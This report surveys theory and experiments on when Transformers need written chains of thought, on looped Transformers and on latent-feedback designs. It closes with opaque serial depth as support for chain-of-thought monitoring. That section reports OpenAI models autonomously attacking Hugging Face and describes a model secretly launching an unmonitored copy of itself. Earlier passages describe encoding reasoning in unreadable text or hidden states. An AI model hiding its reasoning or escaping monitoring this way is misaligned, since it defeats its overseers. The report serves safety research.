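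Even when a solution without a chain of thought exists, training may not find it. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) derives upper bounds on the error of a model that has learned parity from examples. The bound grows linearly with string length if the model writes intermediate results, and exponentially if it answers in one pass. This makes the advantage of a chain of thought plausible, but because these are only upper bounds, they don't prove that learning in one pass must fail.

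### One long chain or many short ones

Extra compute can go into one longer chain, or into many short chains whose answers the system combines by a vote. In *Let Me Think!*, Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025) compare the two on a task where a graph has two separate parts and the model must decide which of two end points is connected to the start. Assuming that TC0 doesn't contain every problem in L, they prove that a vote among polynomially many chains of fixed length does barely better than random guessing. A single chain of polynomial length solves the task.

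A simplified model in which each step of a chain looks up the neighbours of one point gives more precise numbers. If the two parts are separate paths of 100 links with shuffled labels, 99 lookups are always enough to find the answer. With 49 or fewer, the chance of being right is exactly 50%, so voting among any number of chains doesn't help. The model isn't a proven description of Transformers, but it predicted the experimental results fairly well.

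In the experiments, four-layer Transformers learned to find routes through graphs with dead ends and side routes. Some learned to write only the shortest route. These models couldn't look far enough ahead at a junction to choose the right branch, so they effectively guessed. In the largest graphs, random choices follow the shortest route once in 768 attempts on average, so an even chance of at least one success would take about 530 separate attempts. Models that learned to write out a full search, including the dead ends, were right every time.

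Mirtaheri and colleagues also lengthened a model's reasoning chains by repeatedly retraining it on its own successful attempts. After four rounds, the share of chains that correctly traced a connection in a medium-sized graph rose from 21% to 92%.

Three open reasoning models with 32 billion weights needed roughly a thousand tokens to do better than chance on a similar task, partly because they began by describing their approach. Past a certain length, however, spending tokens on more chains worked better than making one chain longer. Mirtaheri and colleagues tested only graph problems, and they caution that the best mix may differ for other problems. One long chain also worked better on the maths benchmarks that Liu and colleagues discuss.

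### The ceiling of a task

These results concern the best possible Transformer for a task. He et al. instead ask what an already trained model can do without the content of its chain of thought. They define a task's ceiling as the best accuracy that any shallow circuit, meaning one of fixed depth and polynomial size, can reach as the input grows. A single forward pass is a shallow circuit, and so is any fixed number of passes, because their total depth doesn't grow with the input. For example, ten passes through 100 layers add up to 1,000 layers for any input length.

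A task is serial to a greater or lesser degree depending on how often shallow circuits fail. The cups illustrate each case.

| Task | Accuracy from guessing | Ceiling | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add up turns of a dial with 60 positions | 1/60 | 1 | Not serial |
| Track even cup moves, when nearly every list has at most three moves that change anything | — | approaches 1 | Inherently serial |
| Track cup moves drawn from all 120 | 1/120 | 1/60 | Average-case serial |
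| Track cup moves drawn from the 60 even ones | 1/60 | 1/60 | Maximally serial |

On an inherently serial task, every shallow circuit fails on some inputs, but those inputs may be too rare to affect average accuracy. On an average-case serial task, every shallow circuit fails on a fixed share of inputs. On a maximally serial task, no shallow circuit does better than guessing.

The ceiling in the third row is higher than the accuracy of random guessing because a circuit can narrow down the answer. Each cup move is even or odd, depending on whether it takes an even or odd number of swaps. By counting the odd moves, a circuit can find which half of the 120 orders contains the answer and guess among those 60. Restricting the task to even moves removes this shortcut.

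No other shortcut lets a shallow circuit do even slightly better than guessing on random lists of even moves, under the assumption, stronger than TC0 ≠ NC1, that He and colleagues use. Any list can be disguised as a random one by inserting a random move and its reversal between each pair of neighbours, merging these with the moves beside them, and adding random moves at the ends. If a shallow circuit beat guessing on random lists, running it on many disguised copies and combining the answers would solve every list, which contradicts the assumption.

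They prove three theorems about any Transformer, regardless of its training.

Under the necessity theorem, accuracy can't exceed the ceiling if the finished chain is replaced by text that doesn't depend on it, such as filler tokens or a copy of the question. The model then has only the question and one more forward pass to produce its answer.

Under the depth theorem, no shallow circuit can write chains that closely resemble those of a model that beats the ceiling. If one could, the model could use the circuit's chains in place of its own. The circuit and model together would then be shallow but still beat the ceiling, which is a contradiction. The steps of a successful chain must therefore build on one another over a number of rounds that grows with the input.

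After the chain ends, the model produces the answer in one pass or a few. Under the locality theorem, a shallow circuit must therefore be able to compute the answer from the question and the finished chain, so any serial work too deep for that circuit has to happen in the chain.

Checking a chain of reasoning can be much easier than writing it. In a chain of 1,000 cup orders, each order depends only on the previous one and one instruction, so a single pass can check all 1,000 steps in parallel. If the chain skips a long stretch of dependent steps, the pass would have to redo them and could fail.

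### Erasing the chain when the ceiling is known

He et al. trained small Transformers on every task in the table except the second. Models that wrote the running result after each even cup move were always right on lists of up to 128 moves. When the researchers replaced this chain of results with filler, random tokens or a fixed template, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, close to the 1.7% expected from guessing. Models trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer also depended on their chains. On lists of 32 moves, they scored 71% to 80% with their chains and 1.4% to 1.9% without.

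Other models were trained to predict the correct running result at every position, and they answered in one pass. Models with two layers could track about 8 moves, those with four about 30, and those with eight about 110. This is far more than one move per layer, so the models must have been combining moves before applying them. But the number of layers still limited how long a list they could track.

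The experiments fit the theorems but support them less strongly than the match with the ceiling suggests. On the dial task, models trained with a chain also fell to chance without it, even though the ceiling is 1. A low score after erasure may therefore mean only that the model never learned to answer directly.

Four-layer models also failed completely whenever the chain skipped any running results, even if it recorded every second one. Training probably didn't find a way to do two moves between written results. Depth can't explain the failure, since four layers could combine about 30 moves in one pass when training gave them a target at each move. By contrast, Amiri and colleagues could leave out some steps on parity.

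Tests of Qwen3 models raise a similar problem. The prompt described an object that turns from one named orientation to another, with tables giving the effect of each rotation. This task is equivalent to the problem of 60 even moves. With up to 2,048 tokens of reasoning, Qwen3-32B got 62% right for four rotations and 29% for eight. With filler in place of its reasoning, it got 1% for both. Four table lookups should fit easily within its layers, so the failure on four rotations isn't evidence of a depth limit. Scores with filler were equally low when the researchers changed the tables so that a shallow circuit could solve the problems. They had expected filler to cause almost no drop on those problems, and point out that the theorems set only an upper limit on accuracy.

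### Reasoning models on maths problems

The researchers then tested three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 1.5 to 14 billion weights, and Qwen3-32B. They let each model finish its reasoning on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, then changed the reasoning text and made the model answer immediately. Replacing the reasoning with filler lowered the four models' accuracy by 52 to 60 percentage points. Qwen3-32B's accuracy also fell by 82 points on the 2024 AIME contest and 69 on the 2025 contest. Without their reasoning, the models still solved 13% to 33% of MATH-500, with the largest model solving the most.

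The tests were repeated on Qwen3 models that had undergone further reinforcement learning. The table shows MATH-500 results for two of these models, one rewarded for correct answers and the other given random rewards unrelated to its answers.

| Model and reward | Chain intact | Filler | Chain removed | Sentences shuffled | Tokens shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, correct answers | 87% | 32% | 34% | 86% | 33% |
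| Qwen3-8B-Base, random | 70% | 28% | 30% | 67% | 29% |

Shuffling the sentences changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points in the four original models, and by a few points in most of the others. The order of the reasoning may still have mattered, because the model had already done the work in the original order, and one of the shuffled sentences usually still stated the answer. Shuffling individual tokens lowered accuracy about as much as removing the chain, although the correct answer still appeared in 33% to 45% of the scrambled texts.

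Cutting the chain of thought short gave a similar result. On the 2024 AIME, Qwen3-32B scored 13% with the first quarter of its chain, 33% with half and 60% with three quarters. The correct answer already appeared in 16%, 38% and 68% of those partial chains, respectively. The model therefore seems mostly to copy its final answer from the reasoning it has already written.

It is hard to tell what a chain contained by shuffling its tokens. He et al. construct two Transformers that write identical chains and always answer correctly. After the tokens are shuffled, one still answers correctly and the other falls to chance, because they read the chain differently. A drop in accuracy after the chain is erased shows that the model needed its chain, but not that the task was serial. The highest accuracy a single pass could reach on the two benchmarks is unknown, so we can't tell how much of the 52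 to 82 point losses came from problems that no single pass could solve and how much came from problems that these models hadn't learned to solve in one.

### Chains that seem decorative

Several experiments suggest that much written reasoning has little effect on the answer. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, estimated the model's answer after each step of its reasoning. The answer often settled in a single step, well before the reasoning ended, and later steps barely changed its probability. Stopping there shortened the reasoning by up to 55% with negligible loss of accuracy. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) scored how much each step affected the answer, and about 35% of the steps written by Kimi-K2.6 had almost no effect.

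A model has sometimes made its decision before it writes anything. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could often predict from a model's hidden states whether it would use an outside tool, sometimes before it had produced any reasoning. Altering those states reversed the decision in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and the test, and the written reasoning then often justified the new choice.

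These findings are compatible with the theorems, which limit only tasks whose ceiling is below 1. Choosing whether to use a tool may well be possible in a single pass. Question difficulty also matters. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) measured how far the answer in a model's hidden states was ahead of what its text revealed. For DeepSeek-R1, the gap was 0.417 on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, but 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of much harder science questions. On the harder questions, the model seemed to work out the answer as it wrote.

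Even on a serial task, many steps can be unnecessary. He and colleagues prove that if a shallow circuit could write part of a chain from the rest, that part adds nothing to what the model can achieve. Whether a step is needed also depends on the model. Their eight-layer Transformers could track about 110 cup moves in one pass, so they would not need to write out the first 50 orders for depth, while a two-layer model would need most of those steps. A step can also have little effect on its own because another step repeats its result.

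The theorems also don't require a chain to be readable or truthful. A model could track the cups by using a different animal's name to stand for each of the 120 orders and writing those names into a story about a trip to the zoo. Each name would give the next pass the order it needed, so erasing the text would destroy the answer, but a person reading it would learn nothing about the cups.

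## Repeating layers and feeding hidden states back

When a model reasons in writing, each new pass starts at the bottom layer with a token that carries only about 17 bits. Two kinds of design let a model build on its earlier results without writing them down. A looped Transformer runs some of its layers several times before it produces a token. Latent feedback sends a hidden state from a late layer back to the bottom layer, so the next pass can start from it.

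### One block, many runs

A 12-layer model that runs its stack twice for every token stores the weights of 12 layers but performs 24 layer steps. The second run starts from the first run's hidden states at every position, so the information passed between runs doesn't have to fit into a token. In general, running a block of L layers r times allows a chain of r × L layer steps.

A looped model with a fixed number of loops still has a fixed depth, so the same circuit limits apply to it as to any other stack of layers. But the number of loops can change after training, while a standard model needs newly trained weights to get more layers.

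Loops suit the pairing method for the cup-tracking problem because every round combines neighbouring rearrangements in the same way. In the weight-reusing version of Merrill and Sabharwal's construction, each round takes 8 layers, so a block of 8 layers could handle 1,000 rearrangements in ten loops and a million in twenty. The rest of the computation would take 9 more layers.

The Universal Transformer introduced the idea in 2018 by applying a single layer repeatedly. ALBERT, a language model from 2020, also shared weights between layers, mainly to make the model smaller. In their survey *Looped Transformers*, Le, Doan and colleagues (2026) warn against confusing two aims of looping, which are to add depth with a given number of weights and to save weights at a given depth. Success at one doesn't imply success at the other.

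Thinking Machines Lab's model Inkling 2 Mini runs its middle blocks three times per token, according to Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026). *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (Raschka, 2026) discusses "architecture rumors" about GPT-6 Astra that also involve loops.

### Huginn and the repeated prompt

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained Huginn, a looped language model with 3.5 billion weights. Two layers process the text once, a core of four layers runs r times, and two final layers turn the result into a prediction. With r = 32, the eight layers perform 132 layer steps in sequence. Only the core repeats because earlier research had found that the first and last layers of ordinary models do distinctive work, while the middle layers are largely interchangeable.

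If P, R and C are the first layers, the core and the last layers, the computation is:

- e = P(text)
- s₀ = random numbers
- sᵢ = R(e, sᵢ₋₁), for i from 1 to r
- prediction = C(sᵣ)

The core receives e, the processed text, in every loop. A method for finding the square root of x shows why. It starts with any positive guess s and repeatedly replaces it with (s + x/s)/2. For x = 2, a starting guess of 10 leads to 5.1, 2.75, 1.74, 1.44 and 1.4145, and a starting guess of 1 converges to the same value. The starting guess doesn't affect the final result because x enters at every step. Huginn's random starting state encourages the core to settle in the same way, regardless of where it starts. If the text entered only at the start, a process that settled at the same point from any starting state would give the same answer to every prompt.

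During training, the number of loops varied randomly around a mean of 32, occasionally far above it, so the core couldn't rely on one particular count. Training backpropagated errors through only the last eight loops, which kept memory use constant however many loops the model ran. The main run used 795 billion tokens.

Accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, was 49% with 4 loops, 65% with 8, 69% with 16 and 70% with 32. On grade-school maths problems, the model solved none with one loop and 35% to 42% with 32, depending on how the scoring extracts the answer. At 32 loops it does about as much arithmetic per token as an ordinary model with 50 billion weights. Geiping and colleagues found that on hard tasks the one-loop version stopped improving after the first 180 billion training tokens while the full version kept improving, so the later gains on those tasks came from the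 loop.

### Ouro and when to stop

*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes Ouro, which runs its whole stack of layers four times without feeding the text in again. The smaller version has 1.4 billion weights and 24 layers, so it takes 96 layer steps. The larger has 2.6 billion weights and 48 layers, so it takes 192. Both trained on 7.7 trillion tokens, nearly ten times as many as Huginn.

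Ouro also learns when to stop. After each loop, a small gate uses the hidden state to compute the probability of stopping there. Suppose the gate gives 0.2 after the first loop, 0.5 after the second and 0.6 after the third. The chance of having stopped is then 20% after one loop, 60% after two (1 − 0.8 × 0.5) and 84% after three. The model stops once this chance reaches a threshold set by the operator, which happens after two loops for a threshold of 50% and after three for 80%.

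Such a gate is hard to train because it drifts toward always choosing the last loop. Ouro makes a prediction after every loop, and training weights the error of each prediction by the probability of stopping there. Later loops usually predict better, so the gate shifts probability to them, which gives them more of the training signal and improves them further. Zhu and colleagues counter this with a training term that favors spreading the probability across loops. In a second stage, they freeze the rest of the model and train the gate to continue only when another loop reduces the error by more than a small amount. On MMLU, a test of broad knowledge, the gated model scored about 66% with an average of 2.5 loops, against 67% with all four.

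Huginn can stop early without a gate by comparing its predictions after successive loops and stopping when they barely change. With this rule, it used fewer loops on high-school maths questions than on questions about logical fallacies or moral scenarios. The number of loops a model uses therefore doesn't reliably indicate how hard people would find a question.

### The cost in delay and memory

Running the same layers four times takes four times as long per token as running them once, because each run needs the output of the previous one. A stack with four times as many layers of the same width would take just as long but need more weights.

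The key-value cache grows as well, because each loop produces its own keys and values. If Llama 2 13B ran its stack four times, its cache for a text of 8,192 tokens would grow from 6.7 to 26.8 gigabytes, slightly more than its weights take up.

Zhu and colleagues found that much of this memory is unnecessary. While Ouro processes the prompt, every loop needs its own keys and values, and sharing them lowered accuracy on grade-school maths by more than 10 points. While it generates text, all four loops can share the last loop's cache. This lowered the smaller model's score from 78.92% to 78.85%, whereas sharing the first loop's cache lowered it to 18.73%.

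The parallel loop Transformer also avoids most of the delay. The second loop on a token starts from the token's vector plus the first loop's result for the previous token. That result already exists when the new token arrives, so the hardware can run all the loops for the new token at the same time. Later loops read the first loop's cache, plus a window of 64 nearby tokens from their own loop. Delay and cache size stay close to those of a single run. But the chain lengthens by only one run per written token, because each loop builds on the previous token's result.

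### More reasoning, little extra knowledge

The clearest early finding on what loops add comes from Saunshi and colleagues (2025). Le and colleagues report that the study compared a 12-layer block run twice with an ordinary 24-layer model, both trained on 250 billion tokens. The looped model scored higher on maths word problems (34.3 against 29.3) but predicted ordinary text less well, with a perplexity of 7.90 against 7.40 (lower is better). *Extending Reasoning in Typed Decision Models via Adaptive Looping* (Berghaus, Zela and colleagues, 2026) summarises the study as finding that loops nearly match a deeper model on reasoning but not on memorisation.

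Zhu and colleagues tested one explanation by training small models to memorise invented biographies, with details such as each person's university and employer. Models with and without loops both held about 2 bits per weight, as one would expect if facts are stored in the weights.

Repeating layers helped on nested arithmetic, where models had to give the remainder after division by 23 without writing any steps. On the longest expressions, an ordinary 12-layer model scored 34.8%. A 3-layer model scored 11.0% when run once and 92.2% when run four times, which matches the 12-layer model's number of layer steps. But a 6-layer model run twice scored only 35.1%. All the models had the same training budget, so a shared block may have needed fewer examples to learn a rule that applies at every level of the expression.

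Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026) ran the best-controlled comparison in *Towards Looped Models Done Right*, training an ordinary 28-layer model, an ordinary 112-layer model and several looped models on the same 336 billion tokens. The looped models store 28 layers but run 112 layer steps per forward pass. The version below runs 8 layers once, 12 layers eight times and 8 more layers once. The last column gives the share of the gap between the two ordinary models that the looped model closed.

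| Test | 28 layers | Loop, 112 steps | 112 layers | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school maths (GSM8K) | 29.1 | 62.0 | 64.2 | 94% |
| Questions about a passage (DROP) | 31.0 | 39.0 | 40.9 | 81% |
| Competition maths (MATH-500) | 12.8 | 32.8 | 47.6 | 57% |
| Broad knowledge (MMLU) | 39.9 | 47.3 | 54.9 | 49% |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 25.2 | 28.6 | 38.8 | 25% |

The results broadly agree with Saunshi's, but "nearly matches on reasoning" is too strong for competition maths, where looping closed little more than half the gap. Harder maths may depend more on memorised methods, which need weights to store them.

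The same experiments tested Huginn's other design choices. Feeding the text in again at every loop helped most where the prompt contained detailed instructions or examples. It raised scores by 6.6 points on a set of hard reasoning tasks with worked examples and by 4 to 5 points on two coding tests, but lowered them by 3.6 points on competition maths and 2.5 on grade-school maths. The random starting state gave no consistent benefit. In a mixture-of-experts version, a looped model beat a 112-layer model on grade-school maths and questions about a passage, with a quarter of the weights and the same amount of arithmetic.

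Huginn shows a similar split when compared with an ordinary 32-billion-weight model trained on the same number of tokens. It scored 31% on MMLU, against 59% for the ordinary model, but about the same on grade-school maths and twice as high on competition maths. Its training text leaned heavily towards maths and code, so the loop doesn't account for all of its strength in maths.

Several groups began to work out scaling laws for loops in 2026, but they differ in what they hold constant. *Improving Test-Time Scaling with Adaptive Looped Transformers* (You, Fu and colleagues, 2026) lists studies that match the number of weights, the arithmetic per token, or both. Looping adds computation when the number of weights is fixed, but reduces the number of weights when the depth is fixed. Le and colleagues report that Schwethelm and colleagues compared models of the same depth and found that one with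 four loops predicted text worse than one with separate layers. Xiong and colleagues note that, for the same training compute, it can be better to send the error signal back through all of a few loops than through only part of a longer run.

### Where the gains end

Zhu and colleagues ran Ouro with one to eight loops, although it was trained with four. The first column of scores is for the smaller base model, and the second is for the larger model after training on written reasoning.

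| Loops | MMLU, 1.4 billion weights | AIME 2024, 2.6 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.2% | 3.0% |
| 2 | 60.4% | 52.0% |
| 3 | 66.7% | 70.3% |
| 4 | 67.5% | 64.7% |
| 6 | 65.8% | 56.3% |
| 8 | 64.5% | 39.0% |

The scores above four loops measure how well the model performs with more loops than it was trained to use. Zhu and colleagues began training with eight loops, but cut the number to four after 3 trillion tokens because of sudden jumps in the error.

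Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) avoided this mismatch in *LoopCoder-v2* by training a separate 7-billion-weight coding model for each number of loops from one to four. On SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to fix real bugs in software projects, the models scored 43.0% with one loop, 64.4% with two and 27.6% with three. The second loop made most of the useful changes, and later loops partly reversed each other's changes.

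These models use the parallel design, in which every loop after the first starts from the neighbouring token's state. The measured mismatch was roughly constant from loop to loop, while the benefit of each loop shrank. According to the paper, the third loop therefore does more harm than good. Sequential loops don't have this mismatch. Huginn was still improving slightly between 16 and 32 loops, and the looped models of Huang and colleagues ran their core eight times, so the limit of two loops probably applies only to the parallel design.

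Gains are also small because most tokens don't need the extra depth. In one study, You et al. added loops to an ordinary Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion weights in the last stage of training. On AIME problems, the looped versions were less accurate than the plain model at the same total computation, because the plain model could use that computation to write longer reasoning. In the Ouro-style version, a second loop left the prediction error practically unchanged for 52% of tokens and made it worse for 22%.

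They then trained the model and a stopping rule together, using the measured benefit of each further loop as the signal to continue. With a maximum of two loops, the average over ten benchmarks rose from 37.7% to 40.6%, with 21% more arithmetic per token. With a maximum of eight, it reached 42.5%, with about 2.4 times the arithmetic. On the AIME problems, the adaptive model's final score was about 3.4 points above the plain model's best score at matched compute. The plateau in the other looped models therefore came partly from running loops on tokens that didn't need them.

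Loops should help most on long chains, and Berghaus and colleagues found that they do. Their models choose between fixed options in one pass, so they can't reason in writing. The team fine-tuned each model to run the middle third of its layers up to four times. Some of the problems give a list of statements such as "A is left of B" and ask where one object lies relative to another. When a problem needed a longer chain than any in training, the three encoder models gained 17 to 23 points. Giving each run its own layers worked almost as well but needed nearly twice as many weights.

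### Loops that drift

A model that could run more loops on harder problems would come closest to escaping a fixed depth, but Ouro becomes less accurate when it runs more loops than it did in training. In *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) measured a 20.47% fall from peak accuracy on grade-school maths when the smaller Ouro ran eight loops. To find the cause, they studied one-layer models trained to add four-digit numbers with four loops.

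The outcome depended on where the model rescaled its vectors. With pre-norm, the running vector keeps growing, as it does in ordinary deep stacks, but a loop can continue until the vector leaves the range the block can handle. With post-norm, the vector stays within bounds but soon settles at a state that gives wrong answers. Separate first and last layers, as in Huginn, made little difference. Varying the number of loops during training helped a lot, especially with one form of pre-norm.

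Ideally, the loop would settle at a fixed point, a state that the block maps to itself, and that state would give the right answer. Near a fixed point, each loop multiplies a small deviation by a roughly constant factor. If the factor is 0.9, about 4% of the deviation remains after 30 loops, and if it is 1.1, the deviation grows 17-fold. The researchers added a training penalty that lowers the largest such factor, and combined it with random loop counts. Peak accuracy rose by 4.01%. Extra loops still made the model worse, but the fall in accuracy after eight loops shrank from 20.47% to 8.26%.

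A looped model's hidden state can also keep changing after its answer has settled. Park and Rusch (2026), in *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think*, studied small looped models that solve puzzles such as Sudoku and mazes. Near a solution, one slowly fading oscillation could keep the hidden state changing after the rest of it had converged. When they removed the oscillation close to the solution, the state settled sooner and the answer stayed the same. Removing it earlier made the model worse, so the oscillation seems to help at first. Looping until the hidden state stops changing may therefore run more loops than needed. The experiment covered only puzzle models and doesn't measure how many loops a language model can use.

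### Passing a hidden state to the next token

Latent feedback passes a hidden state from one forward pass to the next. Coconut (Hao et al., 2024) uses the last layer's hidden state as the next input in place of a token. The model can take several of these steps, called continuous thoughts, before it writes an answer. Each thought is a full pass, so six thoughts add as many layer steps as six written tokens and take about as long. But each thought passes on a whole vector instead of a single token. Training is the main obstacle because no one can supply the correct thoughts for the model to copy. Coconut starts from written reasoning and gradually replaces the written steps with thoughts.

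The full-bandwidth Transformer of Wang and colleagues keeps writing ordinary tokens and feeds back the hidden state alongside them. If e is the vector of the token just chosen and h is the last-layer state that produced it, the next input is

(W_H h) ⊙ σ(W_G e)

where W_H and W_G are learned matrices, σ squeezes each number into the range from 0 to 1, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The state supplies the content, and the token determines how much of each entry gets through. Wang and colleagues chose this form because they feared that simply adding the two would let the model learn to ignore the state, though a small test of addition showed no sign of that. The two multiplications take 4d² operations, while a single layer takes about 32d² or more, so the cost is well under 1% of a pass.

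Training is harder, because feedback runs from token to token, while a model normally trains on all positions at once. Wang and colleagues approximate the feedback with repeated parallel passes:

1. The first pass is an ordinary one, with no feedback.
2. The second pass moves every last-layer state one position to the right, combines it with the token there, and runs the whole stack again.
3. A third pass does the same with the states from the second.

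With k passes, feedback can travel k − 1 tokens. When training uses several passes, the model learns from its predictions in all of them, but most of training uses only the first pass.

### Why a few three-pass batches mattered

For a model with 1 billion weights and 200 billion training tokens, Wang and colleagues used one pass for 75% of training and two for the remaining 25%. The model predicted well after two passes, but its errors and hidden states became unstable when the feedback ran for longer. That would make it useless for generating text, where feedback continues for hundreds of tokens. When they changed the mix to 75% one-pass, 22% two-pass and 3% three-pass batches, the prediction error stayed flat through 30 rounds of feedback, and a test with 1,000 rounds showed similar stability.

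A plausible reason is that the third pass is the first in which the model receives states that were themselves produced with feedback, as it does at every step of generation after the first few. The states fed back in the second pass were all produced without feedback. Wang and colleagues say the exact reason for settling after three passes is unclear. They suggest that keeping the token vectors the same in every pass and training on every pass's predictions both help. They also rescale the states and add a little noise, and report that some schedules that used less computation failed to converge.

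### What the feedback bought

The new mix takes 28% more compute than ordinary training (0.75 + 2 × 0.22 + 3 × 0.03 = 1.28). After both were instruction-tuned, the model trained with this mix on 200 billion tokens roughly matched a standard model trained on 400 billion. Another run used 400 billion tokens, with three passes for a quarter of training, and took 1.5 times the ordinary compute. The table compares the resulting model with standard models of the same size. The feedback model read each prompt twice.

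| Test | Standard, 400 billion tokens | Feedback, 400 billion tokens | Standard, 1 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 68.4% | 73.1% | 70.1% |
| MATH-500 | 46.4% | 48.8% | 47.4% |
| HumanEval (coding) | 44.9% | 48.8% | 50.0% |
| MBPP (coding) | 40.3% | 42.3% | 41.9% |

Wang and colleagues describe the overall result more cautiously, saying that their models match or approach standard models trained on about 1.5 times more tokens. By that estimate, feedback saves little training compute, since the extra passes use most of the compute saved by training on fewer tokens. The benefit is a better model from the same training text, with almost the same compute per generated token. The models are small, and several differences are only a point or two.

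Before instruction tuning, the models often wrote fewer tokens to reach their answers when feedback was on, as one would expect if some intermediate results stayed in the hidden state. The effect weakened afterward, perhaps because the example solutions used for tuning came from models that had to write everything out.

Feedback doesn't make generation deeper in the sense of this report. Wang and colleagues stress that each step is on the order of L layers deep with or without it, so writing T tokens involves a chain on the order of T × L layer steps in both cases. In an ordinary model that chain runs through the written tokens, and feedback lets more information pass from one step to the next. A hidden state might carry the order of a shuffled deck of cards from step to step while the model writes about something else. The long chain would then bypass the readable text, which raises the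 model's opaque serial depth. Reading the prompt twice does add depth, because the first written token can then have 2L layer steps behind it.

Feeding hidden states back also complicates serving. A system that resumes an old conversation can't rebuild the cache exactly from the text in one pass, because the text doesn't contain those states. Three parallel passes came close. On four test answers, they produced the same most likely next token as the original cache at 99.88% of positions.

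### Reading more than the last layer

Xiong and colleagues found that a late intermediate block was a better source of feedback than the last layer. They fed back the hidden state after each block in turn, and the best block was the seventh of eight in one model and the eighth of ten in another. The last layer specialises in predicting the next token, and the next pass receives that token anyway.

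Attention Latent Feedback lets every attention and feed-forward step read the previous token's results from its own level and all the levels above, which ordinary attention can't do. A softmax over those levels sets how much each contributes. The model also combines the previous token's last-layer state with the current token's input vector. Training uses two parallel passes in the last quarter of pretraining, so it takes about 25% more compute than ordinary training.

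In mixture-of-experts models with 1.6 to 4 billion weights, this lowered prediction error more than full-bandwidth feedback did at all three sizes tested. The smallest model matched a standard one trained on 1.38 times as many tokens. The largest model's average accuracy on seventeen benchmarks rose from 45.1% to 47.0%, and running it took about 1.1% more arithmetic.

A version in which each step reads only its own level and the next three steps up kept 89% to 94% of the reduction in error, so most of the benefit doesn't come from returning the deepest results to the bottom. With feedback at the same level, the model could work like a recurrent network, updating a running state such as the order of the cups at every token without needing another layer for each update. This works only if the model processes tokens one at a time. A prompt processed in two parallel passes gets only the depth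 of two passes, however many rearrangements it contains.

### Comparing the designs

The table takes an ordinary stack of L layers as the unit for weights, delay and cache, and applies while the model is writing.

| Design | Weights | Delay per token | Cache | Layer steps added per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary stack | 1 | 1 | 1 | L |
| Ordinary stack, r times as many layers | r | r | r | r × L |
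| Whole stack looped r times | 1 | r | r, or about 1 with sharing | r × L |
| Parallel loops | 1 | about 1 | about 1 | L |
| Continuous thoughts (Coconut) | 1 | 1 for each thought | one more position for each thought | L for each thought |
| Full-bandwidth Transformer | about 1 | about 1 | 1 | L |
| Attention Latent Feedback | about 1 | about 1 | about 1 | L |

Looping adds depth but takes more time. While a looped model runs its layers four times, an ordinary model could write four tokens and run just as many layers in sequence. The looped model would have the advantage when the intermediate results are too large to fit in a few tokens, as with the 500 partial results left after the first round of pairing 1,000 cup moves.

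## Measuring the computation between readable tokens

Loops and continuous thoughts can extend a model's chain of steps, as written reasoning can, but people can read only the written reasoning. Developers rely on readable reasoning for chain-of-thought monitoring, in which a person or another AI model checks it for signs of misconduct. In July 2026, several OpenAI models autonomously attacked the company Hugging Face. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step* that Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, noted that reading the models' chains of thought was one of the only ways to piece together what had happened.

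The depth limit gives monitoring some theoretical support. If a plan takes more dependent steps than one forward pass can perform, part of the planning has to go through the text. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give the example of a model secretly starting a copy of itself that its developer doesn't monitor. This probably takes several rounds of planning and revision, some of which a monitor may catch. To judge how strong this argument is for a particular model, researchers need to know how many dependent steps the model can take before producing readable text.

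### From layers to circuits

The number of layers is only a rough measure of the computation between readable tokens. Developers disagree about what to count as a layer, and the count misses loops and feedback. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* adds that it is unclear whether a normalisation step should count as its own layer, and that an attention layer should perhaps count as deeper than a single matrix multiplication.

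The paper's authors, Jonah Brown-Cohen, David Lindner and Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, instead define a network's depth as that of the shallowest circuit that computes the same function. The wires of these circuits carry numbers instead of bits. Each gate adds one step and has to be of one of two kinds:

- an operation on two numbers whose result for a longer list doesn't depend on the grouping, such as addition, multiplication or taking the larger number
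- a function of one number made up of smooth pieces, such as ReLU or the exponential

No gate can add a long list at once, so a sum of n numbers takes log₂n steps, rounded up. The number of gates may grow at most polynomially with the number of weights, which rules out giant lookup tables. The definition also assumes all numbers have the same fixed precision, because a gate that handled numbers of unlimited length could do a lot of work in one step.

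A single circuit represents the computation of everything the model writes, with one copy of the network for each token and wires from each output token to all later copies. The person doing the calculation chooses which points in the circuit count as readable, usually the input and output tokens. The opaque serial depth is the largest number of steps needed to compute any readable point from the other readable points. For an ordinary Transformer, that is the depth of the forward pass for the last token, when the text is longest.

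Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest judging whether a point is readable either by testing whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from that point alone, or by looking at what training optimised it for. Pretraining encourages the model to use tokens as they are used in human writing, while reinforcement learning on hard problems encourages it to use whatever tokens are useful, regardless of their usual meaning. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think pretraining still has the stronger influence on written reasoning, but that this could change if developers greatly scale up reinforcement learning.

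Finding the shallowest circuit is probably intractable, but the depth of any circuit that computes the function is an upper bound on the minimum depth. The proposed algorithm starts at a readable point and works backwards. At each operation, it adds the operation's depth to that of its deepest input, stopping when it reaches another readable point.

A small example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four ReLU units each, and one output.

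| Part of the network | Multiply | Add up | ReLU | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Second hidden layer | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Output | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

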